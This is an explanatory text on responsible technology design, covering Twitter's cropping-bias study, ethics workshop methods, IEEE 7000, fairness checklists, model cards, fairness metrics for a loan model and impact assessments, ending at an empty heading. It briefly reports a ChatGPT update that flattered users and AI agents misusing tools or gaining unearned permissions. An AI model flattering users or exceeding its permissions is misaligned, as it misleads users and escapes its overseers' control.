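Twitter used to crop large photos automatically so that they would fit in people's feeds. A model predicted which part of a picture viewers would look at first and centred the crop there. In autumn 2020, users posted pictures of a white person and a Black person together, and found that the preview often showed only the white face. Others complained that the model cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before launch and found none, but that it needed to do more analysis.

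People share the most striking examples, so the users' examples couldn't show how often the problem occurred. Kyra Yee and colleagues at Twitter therefore paired photos of people from different groups and recorded which person the model selected. They reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) that the model favoured white people over Black people and women over men. They didn't find that it systematically focused on women's bodies. The tests supported the complaint about race much better than the one about women's bodies, and Twitter would have missed this difference if it had relied on either the public examples or its own earlier test.

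The model scored every point in a picture. Part of the trouble was that it centred the crop on the highest score, so a tiny difference could decide who was visible. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.49, the preview showed the first and might cut out the second.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using this kind of cropping rather than adjust the model until it chose each group equally often. They argued that fairness formulas couldn't capture everything that was wrong with it. Even a model that treated groups equally on average would cut individual people out of their own photos, and the person posting the picture would have no say in the crop. In 2021 Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions in full on phones, with a preview of how each would look. It kept some cropping for unusually shaped images.

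In this case a concern changed the product, though it was easier to act on than the one at Amazon. Showing the whole photo solved the problem for most pictures, and there is no obvious reason it would have cost Twitter much money. The company already faced public criticism, too. The researchers worked for Twitter, which gave them access to the model but meant they were examining their own employer. Their published findings contradicted the company's earlier reassurance, so a whitewash is unlikely.

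### What separates the three decisions

Employees at Amazon and OpenAI noticed problems before the public learned of them. Better training in spotting ethical problems might have helped OpenAI's testers describe what they sensed. It would have done little for Amazon's designers, who already had surveys, test results and a working alternative. The designers needed authority over the page, or a superior who judged Prime by something other than subscriber numbers.

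The harm also improved the metrics at both companies, because people who had signed up by accident counted as members and flattered users gave good ratings. More testing can then make a decision worse, since each favourable result makes the people with doubts look less reasonable. Twitter's researchers avoided this by designing a test of the complaint itself.

How quickly each company corrected the problem seems to have depended partly on whether users could see the harm. ChatGPT's users could read the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An accidental Prime member might not notice a charge among other Amazon purchases for months. Amazon had already built clearer pages and could have restored them quickly, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the delay. Revenue probably explains at least part of it. A promise to fix problems after launch is therefore safest when users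 can see those problems and complain.

### Why public records show mostly failures

The FTC might never have seen much of the evidence about Prime without a leak to the press. It alleges that Amazon at first proposed searching the files of eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant information, and handed over fewer than 9,000 documents in a year. When Business Insider published leaked material in March 2022, the FTC realised that Amazon hadn't given it much of this and demanded more.

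Even then, the dispute over documents continued for years. Amazon had labelled many of them confidential legal communications, and one employee had written that clarity was a "privileged and confidential" topic. In an earlier *Order*, from June 2025, the district court gave the FTC 90 more days to investigate documents that Amazon had produced late, and awarded it the costs of doing so. The judge didn't yet decide whether Amazon had acted in bad faith.

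Decisions that go well rarely leave such a record. If Amazon had adopted the clearer page in 2018, customers would have seen a button that mentioned a free trial. There would have been no leak or lawsuit, and nobody outside the company would have known that anyone had argued about the page. Twitter's success became public largely because the complaint was already public.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often companies act on ethical concerns. Suppose one company resolves 95 of its 100 serious concerns and another resolves only five of its 100. If one neglected concern from each company ends up in court, outsiders may conclude that the two are equally bad. Many failures also stay hidden, especially when the people harmed don't know they were harmed, so researchers can't simply assume that companies behave better than their court files suggest.

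The evidence within each case is also selected. The FTC's lawyers searched for messages that would help them win, and an employee's angry email is more quotable than a meeting in which colleagues agreed to fix something. The OpenAI testers' remark that the model felt off stands out in hindsight because they were right, and nobody has reason to publish a similar remark about an update that turned out fine. A fairer sample would have to include decisions that researchers chose before anyone knew the outcome, for example by taking every tenth concern from a company's task list and following it to release. Few companies would agree to that, and their lawyers might reasonably advise against it.

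## Workshop methods for raising ethical questions

Most ethics-focused methods are better at helping people find and describe a problem than at helping them win an argument about it. They would probably have been more useful to OpenAI's testers than to Amazon's designers.

### What 63 methods have in common

The 63 methods that Chivukula and colleagues analysed came mainly from web searches in 2020. The researchers left out fairness toolkits, codes of ethics and accessibility methods, which others had already studied. They also left out broad theories that gave designers no definite steps to follow.

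They classified each method partly by its "core", the main thing its users do, and a method could have several. In 32 methods, users identify the values at stake in a design. In 21, they look at something familiar from an unfamiliar angle, and in 10 they apply a critical theory. The remaining cores also occur in ordinary design methods: evaluating a design (26), framing a problem (20), generating ideas (15) and building consensus (2).

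People using these methods most often start with an existing design or product. They might tell stories about it, score it or map its effects. They usually finish with a list of values, risks or ideas. Only four of the methods produce a plan for what to do next.

Most of the methods (54) are meant for people working in industry. Of these, 28 are for designers and 17 are for technology professionals, but only one is for managers. Forty methods are suited to the stage when a team explores a problem, 34 to design evaluation, nine to initial planning, and seven to the launch or the period after it.

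This distribution is awkward because product managers often set the goal during planning and executives can overrule everyone at launch. A designer who finishes a workshop with a good list of values still has to persuade them. But the counts are only a rough guide to what exists. For example, the collection doesn't include consequence scanning, which teams can use from the first idea onwards.

Practitioners may also have trouble finding a suitable method. Of the 63 methods, 28 appeared as academic papers, many of them behind paywalls, and the descriptions share little vocabulary. Gray, Chivukula and colleagues (2022), in *Scaffolding Ethics-Focused Methods for Practice Resonance*, drew on interviews with 25 practitioners to build a website that sorts the methods by what a person wants to do. They replaced labels such as "Framing + Eliciting Values" with plainer ones. The interviews also brought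 up a need for the strength to speak up to a team about values, which a worksheet can't easily provide. Their lab, the UX Pedagogy and Practice Lab, also offers a workshop in which teams build their own action plans from parts of existing methods.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues have been developing value sensitive design since the mid-1990s. It is a design approach that identifies the people a technology affects and builds their values into its requirements. A value, in this approach, is something important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe three kinds of investigation:

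- In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects, which values are involved and what those values mean.
- In an empirical investigation, it studies people, for example through interviews, surveys or experiments.
- In a technical investigation, it examines how a technology supports or hinders a value, or builds a version that supports it better.

One of their early projects concerned cookies, the small files that websites store in a person's browser. The researchers first defined informed consent as requiring that people receive and understand accurate information, and that they be competent, free from pressure and able to say no. They then checked how well two popular browsers had met this standard since 1995. In 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default, without telling new users.

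The researchers built a browser sidebar that listed cookies as they arrived and let people click on one to manage it. Trials with users showed that their definition of consent was incomplete. If a browser asks for consent too often, people stop reading and answer by rote, so the researchers added "minimal distraction" to their criteria. They move back and forth between the three investigations because they couldn't have found this problem by thinking about consent in the abstract.

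Teams using value sensitive design can begin with a value, a technology or a group of people, and choose whichever techniques suit the project. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe 14 techniques and say that no simple algorithm or checklist is enough to guide the work. This flexibility is useful to researchers but can be a problem for a company, because a team can study values for weeks without having to settle anything, and nobody is required to use the findings in the product.

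### An assistant that sends the first message

Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to message anyone who hasn't used it for three days. The message might mention the last conversation, for instance by asking how a job interview went. The product manager hopes more people will come back.

A team using value sensitive design first lists the people the product affects, both those who use it (direct stakeholders) and those who don't (indirect stakeholders).

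| Who | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who forgot a task (direct) | A useful reminder | Mild annoyance | Helpfulness |
| Users who stopped on purpose (direct) | Probably none | Pressure to resume a habit | Autonomy |
| Lonely users (direct) | A feeling of company | Growing dependence on the assistant | Wellbeing |
| People whom users have discussed (indirect) | None | A notification that reveals something about them | Privacy |
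| Friends and family (indirect) | Perhaps a better organised friend | Less of the user's time | Relationships |

The values conflict. A message that mentions the job interview is more helpful than a vague one, but a colleague who glances at the phone could learn from it that the user wants to leave their job. A reminder that one person needs may also put unwanted pressure on another.

The team would then interview users. Suppose it shows three versions of the message to 40 people who recently went three days without opening the assistant. Six strongly object to a general message asking them to come back. Five strongly object to a message about their last conversation, although 25 like it. Nobody strongly objects to a reminder that users request themselves, and 22 like it.

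Friedman and colleagues describe a technique for such choices called value dams and flows. The team first drops any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, and then favours the most appealing of those left. Researchers have used a threshold of about 7 to 10 percent, but consider the right figure an open question. Here that would be three or four people, so the team would drop the first two versions, including the most popular one. It would keep the reminder that users request.

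Finally, the team would build a prototype. The team might find that offering a reminder after every conversation annoys users, as the cookie research would suggest, and have the assistant offer one only when a user mentions a future event. The resulting requirement could be: "The assistant messages a user first only if the user has asked for a reminder, and the notification doesn't show the topic."

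### The same feature in a consequence scan

Consequence scanning is a much quicker method, a meeting that the British think tank Doteveryone designed to fit into the short work cycles many software teams use. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* recommends holding one when a team first conceives a product, when it plans future work and when it creates a feature. Participants answer three questions: what the intended and unintended consequences are, which positive ones they want to focus on, and which ones they want to mitigate.

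According to Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, the organiser posts the intended consequences, and everyone quietly writes down other possible consequences. The group puts similar notes together, then quietly adds more. It sorts the notes into things it can act on, only influence or only monitor. Participants vote on which consequences to encourage or mitigate, discuss what they can do and assign responsibility. They can put the resulting tasks straight into the backlog.

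For the assistant, the organiser might post "more people return". Participants could add that some users will finish forgotten tasks, that a notification might reveal a private conversation and that annoyed users might switch off all notifications. Someone should also question the organiser's note, because the feature is meant to bring back even people who stopped on purpose. mySociety, a charity that has used the method, stresses that intended consequences aren't always positive.

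The team could act on the privacy problem by keeping the topic out of the notification, and could perhaps influence the executives who set the target for returning users, but it could only monitor whether rival assistants start sending similar messages. By the end of the meeting, a designer might have agreed to rewrite the notification and add an off switch, a developer to limit the assistant to one message, and a data scientist to count how many people turn notifications off. Everyone who was inactive for three days would still get that one message.

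The first method produced an assistant that contacts users only with their permission, while the second produced one that contacts them more politely. A scanning team could also have thought of letting users request reminders, but someone in the room would have had to suggest it, and the employees who build an assistant may not include anyone who has deliberately stopped using one.

The methods also treat minority views differently. A few strong objections can rule out an option under value dams and flows, whereas a consequence that worries only one participant in a scan will probably get few votes. If that participant is the only one who has worked with vulnerable users, the group could overlook the most serious problem.

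But consequence scanning is more practical for a team that launches next week, which has time for a meeting but not for 40 interviews. The tasks it produces have named owners, so they are also more likely to lead to product changes than an interview report. Salesforce, a business software company, uses the method itself, according to its *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*. Its *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* suggests a narrow scope and a separate meeting in which product managers or other team leads discuss the next step. A concern can still get lost between the workshop and that meeting.

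Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* advises teams to hold the scan before doing the work, because people think more critically about ideas they aren't attached to yet. A sensible compromise might be to start with a scan and then interview users about whatever the team couldn't settle.

### Cards and role play

Cards can make it easier to start a conversation about ethics. The Moral-IT Deck has 52 cards in four suits, covering security, ethics, privacy and law. Most cards have a principle and an open question about the team's technology, such as whether it protects against unanticipated disclosures.

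*The Moral-IT Deck* (Urquhart and Craigon, 2020) describes how teams use a deck of cards with a large printed board. The team writes down what its technology does and the main ethical risk. It picks about five cards related to that risk, ranks them by importance and notes its reasons. It then places another card or a note with a possible safeguard below each one, and below that, whatever might make the safeguard hard to put into practice. The finished board is a record the team can update later.

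Urquhart and Craigon tested their deck with 20 people in five groups, four from research and one from commercial software development. The sessions lasted two and a half hours on average. Group members usually divided the deck between them, so each had cards to explain to the others. Urquhart and Craigon concluded that this gave people a more equal say, whatever their seniority or knowledge of ethics. That is plausible, but they had no comparison groups without cards, and the sessions couldn't show whether any product changed.

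The cards helped participants raise questions more than answer them. One group considered showing users what its camera-based system did with their data by depicting the data as a liquid that filled and emptied. The members wondered whether this would be honest or just a "parlour trick", and didn't reach a conclusion. The topics in a deck also depend on what its designers thought of. Some participants looked for a card on consent and found the topic only within other cards, though they could have written their own on the blank cards provided.

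The Envisioning Cards come from value sensitive design. Each of the 32 cards has a title and picture on one side and a short design activity on the other. They cover stakeholders, time, values and what happens when a technology becomes widespread. Friedman and colleagues report that designers in a project on mobile phones and safety used one card to prompt homeless young people, service providers and police officers to reconsider their designs. Design teams can therefore use the cards with people from outside the company, provided someone invites them to take part.

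In Judgment Call, a game that Stephanie Ballard and colleagues published in 2019, players write fictional product reviews. As Chivukula and colleagues explain, each player draws cards for a rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle. Someone reviewing the AI assistant might draw one star, a user's wife and privacy, and write, "I found out from a notification that my husband had asked a chatbot whether to leave me," which is harder to dismiss than the word "privacy" on a list.

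The main risk is that players mistake their imagination for knowledge. A designer in her twenties may write a moving review on behalf of an 80-year-old man but be quite wrong about what bothers him. Another risk is that players have a good discussion but leave without assigning anyone a task. *What Could Go Wrong?*, the game in the study of license to critique, had the same limitation.

### IEEE 7000

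In 2021, IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published a far more demanding process, standard 7000, which covers the whole path from a product idea to detailed technical requirements. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote it, calls the approach value-based engineering. An earlier account, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), proposed a new kind of employee to guide the process, someone who understands both ethics and technology. In the standard, this person is the Value Lead.

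Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain the steps. The team starts with a description of how the system will operate. Together with a broad group of stakeholders, it then answers three questions, each from an ethical theory:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so participants ask what benefits and harms the system would bring if people used it on a large scale.
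- Virtue ethics is about character, so they ask how long-term use would change the people affected.
- Duty ethics is about principles, so they ask which of their own principles the system affects and are important enough to preserve in society.

If the local culture has another ethical tradition, participants add a question from it. In three case studies, participants came up with an average of 16 to 19 values each. The team groups these into core values, such as privacy, and more specific qualities, such as informed consent, and draws on law and philosophy to add what the participants missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values.

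Next, the team turns each quality into a requirement it can check. For informed consent, it might specify that users can find the information instantly and that a layperson can understand it. The team then asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control for each threat. For example, a requirement might be that the AI assistant messages only people who requested a reminder. One threat is that a software update switches reminders on for everyone, and the control could be an automatic test of that setting before each release. A numbered Value Register links every value to its requirements, threats and controls, so anyone can later trace why a control exists.

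Spiekermann and Winkler argue that value sensitive design lacks a process this strict that companies could follow consistently. They are promoting an alternative, but the Value Register addresses a real weakness, because a requirement with a number is harder to forget than a finding in a report.

The process takes a lot of time and money, and companies must be willing to change the product. In a case study of a telemedicine company, the business purpose was already fixed when the process began, and managers were reluctant to change it. The technology chief of another project, UNICEF's Yoma platform, estimated that the process would change 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. Companies also need suppliers that will open their systems to inspection, and many won't.

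### Whose values should prevail?

All these methods help people notice values, but noticing a conflict between values doesn't settle it. Philosophers have long distinguished between what people care about and what they ought to do. Friedman and colleagues accept this distinction and list whether moral values should outweigh others as a question for designers to investigate. A team could follow their approach carefully, learn that its users disagree about privacy and still not know whose view should win. It may be relevant that Brey (2009) classes value sensitive design as an approach within computer science, not ethics.

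Designers often start from a list of values. Urquhart and Craigon summarise a related criticism from Le Dantec and colleagues and from Borning and Muller, who questioned how such lists come about. One complaint is that the lists favour Western liberal values such as privacy and autonomy. Borning helped develop value sensitive design, so the criticism comes partly from within that approach. Friedman and colleagues think a list can get a team started and make it respectable to discuss values at work, but they warn that people can misuse it to put some values above others that matter just as much.

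One reply is that designers should be open about whose values they are using. In a project to simulate how cities grow, the designers leaned towards protecting the environment but had committed to representing different views fairly. They scheduled regular reviews to make sure that they also treated economic development even-handedly. This makes bias easier to spot and challenge, but it doesn't tell designers what to do when people remain just as divided after all views have been heard fairly.

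The value dams and flows method does give an answer, since strong objections from a small minority are enough to rule out a design. That works well for the AI assistant, because the people who object are the ones it would bother. It would work badly for a button for reporting harassment. If one in ten users strongly objected, some of them might be the harassers. The team has to judge whether objections are legitimate as well as count them.

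IEEE 7000 goes further by naming ethical theories, but participants use these mainly to discover values, and the theories can disagree. A utilitarian might approve of messaging every inactive user if thousands finished useful tasks and a few were slightly annoyed. Someone reasoning from duty might object to pressing people who have chosen to stop, however many others benefit. The three questions make a team less likely to overlook either argument, but they don't provide a way to choose between them.

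The decision comes at the ranking stage, where the standard has seven criteria. For instance, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, and the organisation must consider existing ethical guidelines and not use people merely as a means to an end. In one exercise that Spiekermann and Winkler describe, students visited a fashion shop and found that older customers cared more about getting help than about the privacy of their location. A company following the standard might still have to rank privacy first, or at least high enough to comply with the law.

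This is a fuller answer than value sensitive design gives, but it leaves much of the choice to the company's leaders, who have to accept responsibility for the ranking according to their own principles. Their own targets may also depend on the result. Amazon's executives could have completed the whole process and still decided that a clearer sign-up page would lose too many subscribers. But they would have had to explain in the Value Register how that decision was consistent with not using customers merely as a means.

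## Checklists, documentation, fairness tests and impact assessments

A workshop usually takes a team away from its normal work, but AI developers can use other methods that are part of development itself. Suppose a lender is building a model to decide which loan applications to approve. The team could discuss a fairness checklist at its design meetings, describe its data and model in standard documents, and compare the model's decisions for different groups of applicants. It could also write an impact assessment that describes who the system could harm and what the team will do about it.

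These methods produce records that people outside the team can read, such as test results or signed forms. This makes it easier to hold the team to what it wrote, though a team can also fill in a form without much thought.

### Fairness checklists

Pilots and surgeons often use checklists to remember steps that everyone agrees on, but fairness involves few such steps. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore looked to structural engineering, where checklists help make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. Most AI ethics checklists at the time consisted of yes-or-no questions, and few of their designers seemed to have involved practitioners.

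Researchers designed a checklist with 48 practitioners, including 15 product or program managers, from 12 technology companies. The researchers held 14 interviews, wrote a draft and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. Participants suggested changes and marked the items their teams would find especially easy or hard.

The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages, from the first idea to the period after launch, and suggests existing meetings where a team could discuss each one. When the lender's team first imagines the loan model, it considers who would benefit, who could suffer and whether the system should exist. At a design review, it chooses its fairness criteria and decides how far the model may deviate from them. It then tests a prototype. If the model fails, the team revises it. If revision isn't possible, the team documents why, makes a contingency plan and considers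 abandoning the project. Before launch, it decides when it would withdraw the model, and after launch it keeps checking the results.

The whole team contributes, but someone has to make sure they do. In one scenario the researchers showed participants, a product manager adapts the checklist, shares it and ensures that colleagues use it. The main readers are the team members, although they should report sensitive uses to the company's leaders.

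Participants hoped that a checklist would make it less awkward to raise concerns. One said that, without a set point for objections, the only way to object was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". If fairness is on the agenda of every design review, raising it is a routine part of the meeting.

Some participants worried that teams would game any required score, especially if the company rewarded product managers for appearing to do the right thing. The checklist therefore sets no thresholds. No single threshold suits every product, but without one, a careless team can choose criteria that its model will easily pass.

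Participants expected it to be especially difficult to get advice from the people a system affects and to monitor fairness after launch. Their companies typically tracked metrics like revenue and speed after a launch, but not fairness. These two tasks may also be the most valuable, because they can reveal harms nobody on the team imagined.

A general checklist can be too vague for a particular product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues call this problem decontextualization in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. For a lending product, for example, an item about "relevant stakeholder groups" doesn't mention that self-employed people have irregular incomes, so someone who knows about lending has to add that detail. Deng and colleagues found the same problem across responsible AI toolkits, guidelines and documents, which companies increasingly use.

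### Datasheets and model cards

The lender's team may know little about where its data came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators write the datasheet by answering questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can spot problems early, and then answer the questions as they work.

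One datasheet question is whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, how representative they are. The lender's records show repayments only for people who received loans. If its staff used to reject most self-employed applicants, the records contain little evidence about how reliably self-employed people repay. A new data scientist could learn this from the datasheet and look for better data or advise against using the model for those applicants.

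Gebru and colleagues hope that answering a datasheet's questions will make people think about their data and perhaps change how they collect it, so they don't want companies to automate datasheets. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't prove its description is accurate.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, suggested that developers publish one or two pages with each model they release. The card covers:

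- basic details of the model, such as its version and who developed it
- its intended uses, and uses to avoid
- factors that could affect its performance, such as users' age or the lighting in a photo
- the metrics its developers chose
- the data they tested it on
- the data they trained it on, if they can disclose this
- test results for separate groups and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
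- caveats and recommendations

Reporting a model's results for combinations of sex and race can reveal problems that separate results hide. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. A model card that reported results by sex and by race, but not by both together, could miss the same kind of discrimination.

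Model cards are for many kinds of readers, including engineers choosing a model, policymakers and the people a model affects. If the lender were buying its model, it might learn from the card that the developer had tested the model only on applicants in another country. The lender could then run its own tests or choose a different model.

The main weakness of model cards is that developers write them for their own models and can adapt the suggested sections, so they could leave out a group for which the model works badly. The card also appears after the model is finished, though developers who expect to publish results for each group have a reason to check them earlier.

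### Fairness toolkits and the loan model

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates a model's error rates and other measures for each group of people. A data scientist typically uses one when there is a model to test, and gives it the model's decisions, the correct answers and each person's group. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), a study of how practitioners design such comparisons between groups, calls them disaggregated evaluations. Some toolkits can also reduce the differences between groups, for instance by retraining the model or using different cut-off scores for different groups.

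Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and knows which of them would repay. In practice, it learns this only about the people it lends to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Of these, approved | 540 | 360 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, approved | 60 | 60 |
| Total approved | 600 | 420 |

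The loan model approves 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.70 (42 divided by 60). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, so the model fails this test.

The lender could instead use a measure called equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The model passes this test because it approves 540 of 600 such people in group A and 360 of 400 in group B, which is 90 percent in both cases.

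Both calculations are correct, and they differ because fewer people in group B would repay. Someone could also argue that the lender is being more generous to group B, because about 14 percent of the people the model approves in that group would fail to repay, compared with 10 percent in group A. A toolkit can report all these figures, but it can't determine which of them matters.

The lender can't easily avoid the choice by changing the model. To pass the four-fifths rule without rejecting anyone else, it would have to approve 60 more people in group B. Only 40 of the people it rejected in that group would repay, so at least 20 of the new borrowers would default even if the lender could predict perfectly who would repay. Approving all 40 would also violate equal opportunity, because the model would then approve every good borrower in group B but only 90 percent of those in group A. The lender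 could satisfy both measures exactly by approving 60 people who would all default, but that would hurt the lender and probably the borrowers. It could instead pass the four-fifths rule by rejecting 75 more people in group A, at least 15 of whom would have repaid.

The best argument for comparing approval rates is that the difference in repayment may itself result from unfair treatment. If employers have long paid group B less, its members will find it harder to repay, and a model that satisfies equal opportunity will carry that disadvantage into its lending decisions. The best argument for equal opportunity is that a loan someone can't repay may leave them worse off, so the lender should focus on treating good borrowers alike. Which argument is stronger depends partly on why the groups differ and how much a default hurts people, neither of which the table shows.

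Someone with authority therefore has to choose a measure, preferably before seeing the results, because a team that chooses afterwards will be tempted to pick one that its model passes.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) makes part of this choice for the company's own teams. If an AI system directly affects who gets resources such as finance or housing, the team must compare approval rates across groups and decide how large a gap to allow. The Standard recommends the Fairlearn toolkit for measuring and reducing the gap. The team must then reconsider the design to make the gap smaller, record any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. A team with the loan model could presumably cite the groups' repayment rates as a justifiable factor, and its reviewers would have to decide whether they agreed.

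### Impact assessments

An impact assessment covers more than fairness and ideally begins before there is anything to test. Microsoft's teams typically write one while defining the product, and reviewers must approve it before development starts. Teams update the assessment at least once a year, and also whenever they add a new use and before each new stage of release.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) has four sections on the system, its intended uses, its possible adverse effects and its data, followed by a summary section. For each intended use, the team lists the people the system affects and how it could benefit or harm them. The team also considers which demographic groups need special attention and how much control people will have over the system's decisions. It then describes predictable failures and misuse. In the summary, the team lists all the harms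 it has found, with initial ideas for reducing them, and identifies which of the 17 goals in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard apply.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* says several parts of the assessment, including the list of harms, require teamwork. This is sensible, since a developer may know how a loan model could fail, while someone who answers customers' calls knows how a rejection affects them. Reviewers sign to confirm that people with different expertise contributed.

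Some answers lead to further review. A team must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if use or misuse of the system could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or threaten human rights. The loan model would qualify because it affects access to credit. Such a review can stop a release only if the reviewers have the authority to do so.

The assessment may also produce ordinary development tasks. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate document, is meant to help teams write items for the product backlog. It also warns that an assessment can't certify that a system is fair.

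Researchers at technology companies often work on something years before it becomes a product, so a form about release dates and customers may not suit them. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) developed a template for this group over seven versions, working with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessments or similar work.

All but two of the 25 researchers confused the effects of their findings on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. When asked about harm to society, for example, one described protecting participants' privacy. The template therefore comes with a video that explains the difference.

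Researchers answer 16 questions about their project, its intended uses, its possible effects and their plans for reducing harm. They consider harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. They then judge how likely and how serious each harm is, whether it would fall mainly on a few people, and when it might happen. They can answer the questions about possible effects in any order, since thinking of a harm often brings to mind another group it could affect. They should revisit their answers as the project develops, and write them so that product and compliance teams can understand them.

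In a one-week trial, 15 research interns at a large American technology company spent an average of 81 minutes on the template. One was developing technology for blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern thought of unintended consequences and said they would update the design. Twelve of the 15 agreed that the template had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the negative effects of their research.

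These are encouraging results for a little over an hour's work, but the trial had no comparison group and relied mainly on what interns said about the template. Eight of them didn't agree that they would use it again, partly because of its length. One would use it again if the team planned to discuss the answers at a meeting. An expert who helped with the design said that in another setting, assessments improved drastically after researchers learned that their managers and some executives would read them. People may well put more effort into a form if they expect somebody to respond to it.

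### Generative AI

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. Its answers are harder to compare across groups than approvals and rejections. They might be polite and accurate but still discourage some people from applying.

The lender could test for this by sending the chatbot 500 pairs of questions that are identical except for the applicant's name. If it encourages 430 applicants with names common in group A to apply, but only 380 with names common in group B, the difference is ten percentage points. That result depends on what the testers count as encouragement. A reply such as "You may want to improve your credit score first" could be discouraging, or it could be good advice.

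Listing everyone the chatbot could affect is also hard. Applicants may write in different dialects, mention a husband's debts or give up halfway through. Even five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, and asking 500 questions for each combination would produce 512,000 answers to assess. The company that developed the underlying language model has an even harder job, because other customers may use the same model for homework or medical advice.

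Microsoft's 2022 documents already acknowledged some of these difficulties. The impact assessment template lists text generation as a complex task, for which there may be "no clearly incorrect answer". The Standard aims to reduce stereotyping and demeaning outputs, but teams don't have to set a numerical limit for these as they do for loans. The Standard also recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful outputs. The older forms can still be useful for generative systems. Project MARION Team's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* shows how a New Zealand government team filled in Microsoft's template for a pilot chatbot that provides official information.

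Researchers have been revising the documentation too. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated place for safety tests, while datasheets don't cover how a model performs. It proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further by linking reported results to information about the benchmark and records of individual test runs, including the prompts, answers and settings. Readers need these details because two developers can run the same test differently and get scores that aren't comparable. The cards also come in versions for different kinds of readers, so the lender's managers wouldn't have to read the same one as its engineers.

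Other new tools try to help earlier. Farsight, for instance, suggests possible harms to people while they are writing prompts for an AI application.

Microsoft rewrote its Standard to keep up with these systems. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), some requirements now apply to every AI model, platform or application, and others only in certain situations. For example, conversational systems that remember users have extra rules to help people avoid becoming emotionally entangled with them. Those rules would be relevant to an assistant that starts conversations with lonely users.

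Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This may work better than asking them to describe the risks, because a developer who hasn't thought about emotional dependence can still say whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations. It works only if the people who wrote the questions anticipated the danger, though Microsoft has also added quality checks. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026, but that number doesn't show how often a review improved a product.

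A single assessment before release is less reliable for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions for their users. If the lender lets its chatbot look up accounts and send emails, an error that would be harmless in a conversation could lead to an email being sent to the wrong customer. Microsoft now trains its engineers to look for problems such as agents misusing tools or gaining permissions they shouldn't have. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) also argues that organisations need to watch what these systems do after release and intervene when necessary.

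One of the company's new tools, ASSERT, turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into repeatable tests. The lender might write that the chatbot must give the same advice to applicants with the same finances, and test this again whenever the underlying model changes. The results need checking, especially if another AI system grades the answers, because Microsoft researchers found that such grading can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Someone at the lender still has to write the rules and decide, for example, whether the chatbot should tell a person with little chance of approval not to apply.

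## Experiments with ethics codes, reminders and better data

To find out whether checklists, model cards and impact assessments make its lending fairer, a lender would have to compare results with and without them. Researchers have run a few such comparisons, mostly with simpler aids such as a code of ethics or a written warning. The studies measured different things, so a success in one may mean much less than a success in another.

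An aid could have an effect at any of five points. For the shop's pre-ticked consent box, these would be:

1. Awareness: the designer notices that the box could wrong someone.
2. Stated intention: she says she would leave the box empty.
3. Actual decision: she draws it empty in a real design.
4. Product behaviour: the page that customers see has an empty box.
5. Harm to users: fewer customers get emails they never asked for.

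Effects often get smaller further down this list. Suppose a training course makes 40 out of 100 designers notice a ticked box they would otherwise have missed. Half of them say they would untick it, half of those do, and product managers accept half of the changes. Only five pages end up different, but a researcher who measured only awareness would report an effect on 40 designers.

An aid can also work without the early steps. If the shop's standard page template left the consent boxes unticked, customers would benefit even if no designer thought about consent.

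### A quiz and some classes

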